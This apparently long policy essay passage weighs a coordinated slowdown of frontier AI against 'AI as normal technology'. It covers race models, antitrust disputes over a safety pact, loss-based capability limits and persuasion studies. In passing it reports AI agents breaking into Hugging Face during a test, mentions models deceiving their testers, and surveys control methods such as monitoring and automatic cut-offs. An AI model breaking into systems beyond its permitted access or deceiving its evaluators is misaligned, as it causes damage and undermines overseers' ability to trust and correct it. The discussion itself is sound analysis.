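Suppose a rule required full safety from both teams. The more capable team would still finish first, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the less capable team's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the less capable team could still gain by secretly breaking the rule, so someone would have to check that both teams comply.

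The model's percentages follow from its assumptions and are not forecasts. No developer has yet won the kind of final victory it describes, and companies must also consider laws, customers and their reputations. The model is most relevant to people who accept the superintelligence account, since they think such a victory is possible.

### Adding up, weakest links and best efforts

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by how each country's contribution affects the result. Three of his types apply readily to AI. For example, five developers' efforts at some safety task might measure 9, 7, 6, 5 and 1.

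| Type | What the world gets | Example outside AI | Example in AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total, 28 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software | Shared funding |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort, 1 | Eradicating smallpox | Refusing to help people make biological weapons | Minimum standards for everyone |
| Single best effort | The largest effort, 9 | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a reliable test for deception | One leading project |

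An extra unit of effort on software flaws is equally useful whoever supplies it. With biological weapons, only the developer with the weakest safeguards can reduce the risk, since a terrorist whom four chatbots have refused will use the fifth. Richer developers or governments may have to help that developer meet the standard, as richer countries helped poorer ones eliminate smallpox. A reliable test for deception needs to be invented only once, so it makes sense to support the team most likely to succeed and have it publish the result.

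Applying the wrong remedy wastes money. Even an excellent central laboratory would not reduce the risk from a careless developer that ignored its findings, and a minimum standard cannot require anyone to make a discovery.

The type of public good also changes the incentives. In the game above, benefits add up, so each developer always has a reason to cheat. Suppose instead that caution is worthless unless all five developers are cautious, in which case each gets 5. A developer that trusts the other four now gains 2 by joining them and nothing by staying out. Fines are unnecessary in this case, but developers have to trust each other, because a cautious developer loses 3 if anyone else skips the tests. A slowdown therefore mainly needs verification if one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster, and punishment if the benefits of caution add up.

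Barrett uses a separate category, mutual restraint, for goods that countries provide by not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. A slowdown in AI development also belongs in this category. Restraint is harder to observe than a vaccination campaign, which is another reason to have inspectors.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called AI safety a "global public good" in its September 2024 Venice statement. The statement, whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposes international funds for research into safety and verification, which would suit an aggregate effort. It also proposes that developers present a safety case before they deploy models above certain capability levels, which is a minimum standard. The third proposal, for agreements on emergency preparedness,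 would help countries respond when restraint fails.

### Amodei's proposal

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). By September, Amodei thought a slowdown was necessary.

In January, Amodei considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind and calling for a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents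 could take over the whole internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

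His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

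Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. The evaluators are important because no company can rely on restraint by its competitors that it cannot observe.

The plan does not fully resolve Amodei's objection from January. If a single uncontrolled system anywhere could cause a catastrophe, an agreement among democracies leaves out the developers who may be the weakest link. He hopes American companies can slow down without losing their lead, and his later essay combines cooperation with China and continued export controls. This might provide some extra time, but only about as much as the length of the lead.

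### Who asked for a waiver

The second step raised an antitrust problem that Anthropic had been writing about for some time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper from November 2025, quotes the company's earlier request that regulators publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law allows. Lawfare described frontier developers as afraid that working together would draw attention from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law.

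In September Amodei asked for more than guidance. His essay describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver. The Treasury Secretary treated this request as a plea for a liability shield.

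OpenAI did not join it. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said his company would not wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, who thought no waiver was necessary, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Critics nevertheless attributed the request to the industry as a whole. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulation would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let established companies cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and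 Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse by "Big AI".

The request may have broadened later. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. (In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away.) Ferguson's suspicion is more reasonable when applied to this exemption than to the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

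### The same act as a cartel

The table for the five developers could also describe five oil producers in a cartel, for whom a high oil price is a public good. Suppose each producer that cuts its output loses sales worth 3 but raises the price of oil, and that this increase is worth 1 to each of the five. A producer that cuts alone loses 2. If all five cut, each gains 2, but each is also tempted to cheat.

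Oil buyers lose when producers agree to cut output, whereas the public gains if cautious AI developers prevent a disaster. But a slowdown also delays products that people want, and outsiders cannot tell whether competitors agreed to it because they fear a disaster or because they fear competition from one another.

The consumers' lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, describes the slowdown entirely as a cartel. Filed in California on 18 September, it accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. That would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. They do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. They say the companies made the agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance,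 so their case does not rely on leaked emails.

The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky. This is a harsh inference, since a company that asks whether something is legal may simply want to obey the law. The claim that the companies had an agreement is also disputable. Courts distinguish between competitors who agree on a plan and those who independently decide to do the same thing, and several chief executives praising one essay could be either. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

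An agreement among AI developers may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an exception for dangerous goods would more or less repeal the law. A court could reject a safety argument from AI developers for the same reasons.

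An older dispute shows why judges are wary when competitors say their cooperation serves the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's largest carmakers of using a joint research programme on air pollution to delay equipment that would have reduced it. The carmakers, too, had presented their cooperation as a contribution to public health. They settled without admitting the accusation.

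#### Which description fits

One way to judge whether an agreement among developers to slow down is a public good or a cartel is to estimate its effect on people outside the industry. Nobody has reliable figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the slowdown would cost customers $20 billion in delayed products, and that without it there is a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. If the slowdown halves that chance, it reduces the expected loss by $25 billion and is worth the cost. If it reduces the chance by only a tenth, it saves $5 billion, and customers are paying for an agreement that mostly benefits developers. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is will therefore also disagree about whether the agreement is a cartel.

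The companies' motives are less informative than their critics suggest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition drives a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not want the industry to regulate itself. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a safety rule that binds everyone leaves the leading team in the lead. The leader therefore gives up little under the rule and might propose it out of prudence, self-interest or both.

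Ferguson's point about newcomers depends on what the rules require. According to an August article in Fortune (2026), Amodei has answered similar charges before by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models would spare most small firms. But they would still burden a new company that was catching up with the leaders, the kind of competitor a cartel would most want to stop.

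The terms of a safety agreement between competitors are better evidence of whether it is anticompetitive than its purpose. Competitors who want to prevent accidents need to agree on tests, evaluators and conditions for releasing a model, but they don't need to discuss prices, divide up customers or decide who may enter the market. A limit on how fast models improve is harder to judge, because developers compete partly on quality, and restricting it is also the purpose of the agreement.

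#### Letting someone else decide

Companies may not need an antitrust waiver for safety cooperation that stops short of a slowdown. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more of this cooperation than the debate implies. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue. Companies that register a joint research venture with the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages.

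A slowdown itself would be legally safer if the government ordered it. A company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors, and the consumers' complaint specifically alleges that no agency had compelled the companies to act. An order would also apply to any company that refused to slow down voluntarily.

In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three ideas about who should be in charge. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies, and use access to advanced models and markets to make them comply. Altman's idea is clever economics because even a reckless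 country benefits from a safer world, so the forum needs a benefit it can withhold, such as market access.

The White House chose something weaker. The commitments that six companies signed there in September cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its message as "police yourselves". The accord gives developers common expectations but does not change their payoffs much. A president's approval would not necessarily protect them from an antitrust suit either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal.

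### Agreeing on a limit

On 30 November both companies returned to the subject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from coordination between companies towards legislation. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, sets speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and regulates how fast frontier AI advances. He still opposes stopping development altogether.

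Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress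 and preventing a concentration of power, but treats human control as a reason to restrict competition. Altman and Brockman thus propose a shared minimum standard to address a risk described in the superintelligence account.

A limit needs a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 6. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that each developer individually adopt common limits based partly on loss. The word "individually" may matter in court, because companies that make separate promises are harder to accuse of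 conspiracy. However, promises that refer to one another could still be evidence of one.

thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the measure as one candidate among several and thanked OpenAI for publishing at a cost to itself. Pachocki had acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. That makes them a small public good, but it is also the kind of information that Armstrong and colleagues found could make a race more dangerous. If limits follow, publication may well be worth the risk. If they do not, developers will merely know more precisely how far behind they are.

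On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss measures only the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Models learn to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as assistants in the second stage, reinforcement learning. Second, loss is easy to game. Third, a limit on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count.

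The last drawback resembles what happened when England taxed houses by their windows and owners bricked some up. Two developers could have the same loss while one had a much more dangerous model. Kaplan's criticism does not rule out a limit that combines several measures, and Pachocki had also wanted loss to be only one of them. But every added measure gives the companies more to negotiate and a court more to examine. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as one for the laboratories to agree on, and as of early December they had agreed only that it was worth discussing.

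### Safety that customers will pay for

The public-good argument would be much weaker if caution were profitable for each developer. Customers do not want an AI agent that deletes their files or breaks into other people's computers, so a developer with a good safety record may sell more. In the game with five developers, suppose each cautious developer gains extra sales worth 2.5. A developer that runs the tests when no one else does now gains 0.5 instead of losing 2, so all five will run them without a law or an agreement. If the extra sales are worth only 1.5, the developer still loses 0.5, but a small fine for skipping the tests would be enough to make it run them.

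Amodei believes such rewards are strong, and calls the process a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI did match the commitment on evaluators within hours.

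It works best for practices that outsiders can see and for harms that customers would suffer themselves. A hospital will pay for a model that does not leak its patients' records. It has much less reason to pay for a model that is slightly less likely to help a stranger make a weapon, because nearly all of that benefit goes to other people. Customers, like developers, then each hope that somebody else will pay. Some would prefer a model with fewer safeguards, since safeguards sometimes block harmless requests.

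Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to classify because it may have served both the public and the company. Amodei said it was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Thieves could use the weights to do harm anywhere, but the theft would also hurt Anthropic, because the weights are among its most valuable possessions. A company that cared only about profit might have delayed too, though perhaps for less time.

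## AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the assumption behind Amodei's call for a slowdown, that the speed of AI development largely determines how dangerous AI is. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without scientific breakthroughs or drastic laws, and want policymakers to stop basing policy on superintelligence.

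### From the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. A review of their work, published in the online law journal Jotwell, gives a legal example. Training a new language model is invention, using it to build a better research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Invention can be very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slower.

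Building a product takes a long time when mistakes can cause serious harm. In a few hours of playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much each version could drive on real roads. A developer's own tests can also be misleading. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

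Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their co-authors propose that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

Diffusion can take even longer. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same pattern. They cite a survey that found 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

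### Power and control

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes intelligence from power, defined as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes more from technology than from intelligence, and that AI adds to that power as earlier tools did.

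Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that a more capable system must also acquire more power. Bostrom's argument assumes that it will, which is why people who accept the argument put so much effort into giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many ways to control AI systems. At one extreme, a company can rely on alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the model. At the other, a person can approve every action, but this removes much of the benefit of automation, and the person may end up approving everything without looking. In between, a company can audit a system before using it, monitor it, give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. A simpler and more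 reliable program can also supervise a more capable one. Many of these methods come from safety engineering and cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. They expect companies to do it mainly out of self-interest, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

### Accidents, races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the companies that develop and deploy AI should be primarily responsible for preventing accidents, with safety regulation where the market gives them too little incentive to do so.

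"AI as Normal Technology" treats arms races as an old problem with known solutions. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once competed by cutting back on safety, until regulators made them bear more of the cost of accidents. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. The paper's counterexample is social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product, market pressure did not make companies careful, and regulators acted slowly. The paper predicts that some uses of AI will resemble cars and others social media, and it recommends separate rules for each sector. It leaves out military AI, where the pressure to race may be strongest.

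On misuse, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model usually cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not reveal whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. The paper therefore favours putting most defences where attacks arrive, using measures such as email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

Misalignment is the danger closest to the superintelligence account. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They consider a model's deception of its testers an engineering problem, though an important one, and point out that AI can also help detect it.

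The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a difficult case for this argument because the agents did the damage during a test, without first having earned anyone's trust on smaller tasks. OpenAI eventually stopped them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but the incident is evidence against their view that risks arise much more from deploying AI than from developing it.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the risk is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor put it in the same category as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either 0 or 100 percent, and further measurements settled the question. The chance of a nuclear war is different, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Research may be able to settle some technical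 questions about misalignment, but the risk also depends on how much access companies give their systems and how carefully they watch them, which makes it more like the risk of nuclear war. Even a speculative risk can deserve attention, as the asteroid did while its path was uncertain.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, the more important dangers are inequality, mass surveillance, job losses, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. These dangers come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests.

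### Resilience or non-proliferation

Because they rank the dangers this way, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. Resilience is the capacity to absorb and recover from harm whose exact form nobody foresaw.

| | Resilience | Non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical policies | Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger cyberdefences, early warning systems, open models, several competing regulators | Export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, bans on releasing model weights |
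| Who has most control | Users and the businesses that deploy AI | Governments and model developers |
| How it might fail | A disaster too large to recover from | A leak, or a flaw in the few models that everyone uses |

"AI as Normal Technology" gives three main reasons for rejecting non-proliferation. The first is that it would be hard to enforce, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. The second is that it creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could similarly expose every product built on it. The third is that restrictions can deprive defenders of useful tools, as Hugging Face's analysts found when commercial models refused to help them.

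Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. Licensing only a handful of developers might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also give those developers and their governments more power over everyone else. Making models widely available spreads power but could let a dangerous system escape control. They therefore doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work.

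"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that policymakers cannot decide how to respond to AI risk by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its cost. There are no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model to calculate from, so experts' estimates vary wildly. The paper adds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies much more to a ban on building certain models than to public spending on cyberdefence.

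Most of their recommendations would help in either case. They admit that open models and competing regulators might make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Their position has since become firmer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and write that resilience "must become central", with alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences.

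### What "normal" means

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that by "normal" they did not mean "mundane or predictable", although many readers took the original title to mean that AI was nothing special. Powerful technologies routinely have social effects that nobody predicts, and Narayanan and Kapoor count emotional harm from chatbots among the recent surprises. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who consider AI exceptional.

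The guide reduces the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this claim so modest that many readers find it almost tautological. They say that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less so.

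This makes the thesis hard to test as a whole. Almost everyone agrees that people can influence what happens to AI, but they disagree about whether people can do so quickly and effectively enough. The word "normal" also still misleads people, and some critics of the AI industry dislike it. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, rejects the label. The original essay does also make narrower predictions that evidence can contradict.

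### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will far outperform humans at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They name forecasting and persuasion as two areas where people are already close to the limit of what is possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

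In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against some of the best human persuaders they could find. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the main analysis, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies matched AI's average.

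In another of the studies, participants talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

AI has therefore clearly surpassed expert humans at persuasion by text, but this does not quite refute the prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing your mind about a policy is not against your interests, and people often give to charity voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, for the same reason. Their prediction also concerned teams of people with simple automated tools, whereas the debaters and fundraisers worked alone and could not paste in prepared text.

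The results are stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster than people but think speed is irrelevant in most areas, whereas in these experiments it was decisive. The AI typically wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders were apparently far from the limit of what a conversation could achieve.

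In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change most people permanently, though many people now talk to chatbots every week.

Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive. This also counts against relying on defences outside the model. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the truth of what AI tells people will depend more on those who build and deploy it than on its audience.

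There is less evidence against the prediction about forecasting. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but not the best human forecasters, and that they might match the best by around mid-2027. Matching the best forecasters would still not mean meaningfully outperforming them.

### How fast is adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to find evidence of slow adoption. The guide warns against confusing deployment, which makes a feature available, with diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and what for. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share using chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and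 2024.

These figures are old by the standards of AI. Current systems write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Software is therefore a good place to look for faster change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses software to illustrate the stages: a language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals making simple apps are early adopters.

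Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had increased coding activity far more than it had increased software releases. This supports the idea that steps other than writing code limit AI's benefits. A company still has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade customers to use the result, so doubling the amount of code does not necessarily double the number of useful programs.

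But the finding is better evidence for slow effects than for slow adoption. Coding activity could not have risen so much unless many programmers had started using AI, and they did so within a few years. Programming may be unusual because programmers like new tools and can easily test code before releasing it. A hospital has neither advantage, so its experience may be closer to that of the factory owners. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel describes the wider public's adoption of generative AI as ordinary, even boring, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, 2026).

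AI research is the most important area to watch, because AI that speeds up research could produce better AI. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation of this work to increase gradually. In a footnote to the guide, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through self-improvement. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

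Kapoor and colleagues now plan to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended work like this and tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly. The gap is evidence for their view, but newer agents may do better than the ones they tested.

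### Why the past may be a poor guide

AI might remove some of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and answer their questions, whereas electricity could not help factory owners redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles are outside the technology, such as regulation, clinical trials and knowledge that nobody has written down. How much AI can shorten the resulting delays is uncertain and cannot be inferred from the history of electricity.

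In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. If it will, theahura argues, no jobs will be left for humans. Companies can already pay people to record themselves doing a task and train a model on the recordings, so theahura asks sceptics to explain which tasks AI will remain unable to do. The answer also matters for safety, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people to supervise AI. If an AI supervisor becomes cheaper and more accurate than a human one, companies will have a reason to replace the human.

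Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI cannot usefully be called more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. This is close to true by definition, since every improvement in AI also makes the people using it more capable. Chess shows the limits of the comparison, because a human working with a computer could for some years beat a computer alone, but now the human adds almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to speed, which also gave AI its advantage in the persuasion experiments.

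Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be gradual, people may not be able to control it. Social media spread over years, and by their own account regulators were still too slow. Slow adoption also offers little protection from a system that one company is testing, since it can do harm before anyone else adopts it. They acknowledge in their guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. Evidence that software releases are rising slowly is therefore more reassuring about the economy than about safety.

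The most serious objection is that resilience works only if society survives the first failure. Suppose 50 organisations have a model that can help to design a deadly virus, and in any year each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting someone use it to attempt an attack. The chance of at least one attempt is about 5 percent a year. If a law restricts the model to three of these organisations, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. If the government instead leaves the model widely available, but screens orders for dangerous genetic material and stops 95 percent of attempts, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.25 percent, slightly better than under the restriction. If screening stops only 80 percent, the chance is about 1 percent, more than three times as high as under the restriction. (These figures are invented.)

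A government could try defences against ordinary cyberattacks first and improve them after each failure. But it would need to know beforehand how well screening worked against a virus that might kill most of humanity. Combining screening with restrictions on the model would be safer than using either alone, unless the restrictions also kept the model from people developing vaccines and better screening. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments should strengthen these defences whatever they believe about superintelligence. Their case against non-proliferation is weaker for the few dangers from which we could not recover.

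### The "illusion" of general intelligence

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, attacks the superintelligence account more directly. His 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *Artificial General Intelligence*, is subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". By one common definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single system that can do all economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related objection that the list of valuable work keeps changing, because tasks become cheap as machines take them over and people move on to others.

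One of the subtitle's two claims is that general intelligence is an illusion, which theahura would dispute. Someone can also doubt that AGI is a clear concept and still worry about particular abilities. An AI system that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous whether or not its abilities are general. Mueller's criticism is a bigger problem for laws that depend on the term, as the competing definitions in proposals to ban superintelligence show.

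The other claim is that the idea distracts governments. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, made a similar complaint in September, after President Trump told the United Nations that he preferred to call AI "super intelligence". Sinha argues that both this kind of hype and the fear of rogue machines misdirect public concern, and thinks that safety worries had "completely hijacked" the policy debate that month. The Hugging Face breach helped trigger these worries. But much of the debate after the breach was about monitoring, incident reports and who should pay for the damage, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to address.

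## How these descriptions affect the public and legislators

Sinha's complaint that fear of rogue machines misdirects public concern is partly a claim about how people react to what they read, and researchers have begun to test such claims. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*). Some campaigners who fear extinction worry instead that the subject moves hardly anyone to act.

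A description can affect how worried people are, which policies they support and what they do, but these do not always change together. A father who reads about chatbots and suicide may worry more and favour age checks, yet never write to his representative. Concern and support can also differ. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, measures separately whether people see AI as an opportunity or a risk and whether they think it requires regulation. Someone could answer that AI is always an opportunity and still want rules for it.

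### Do extinction stories distract people?

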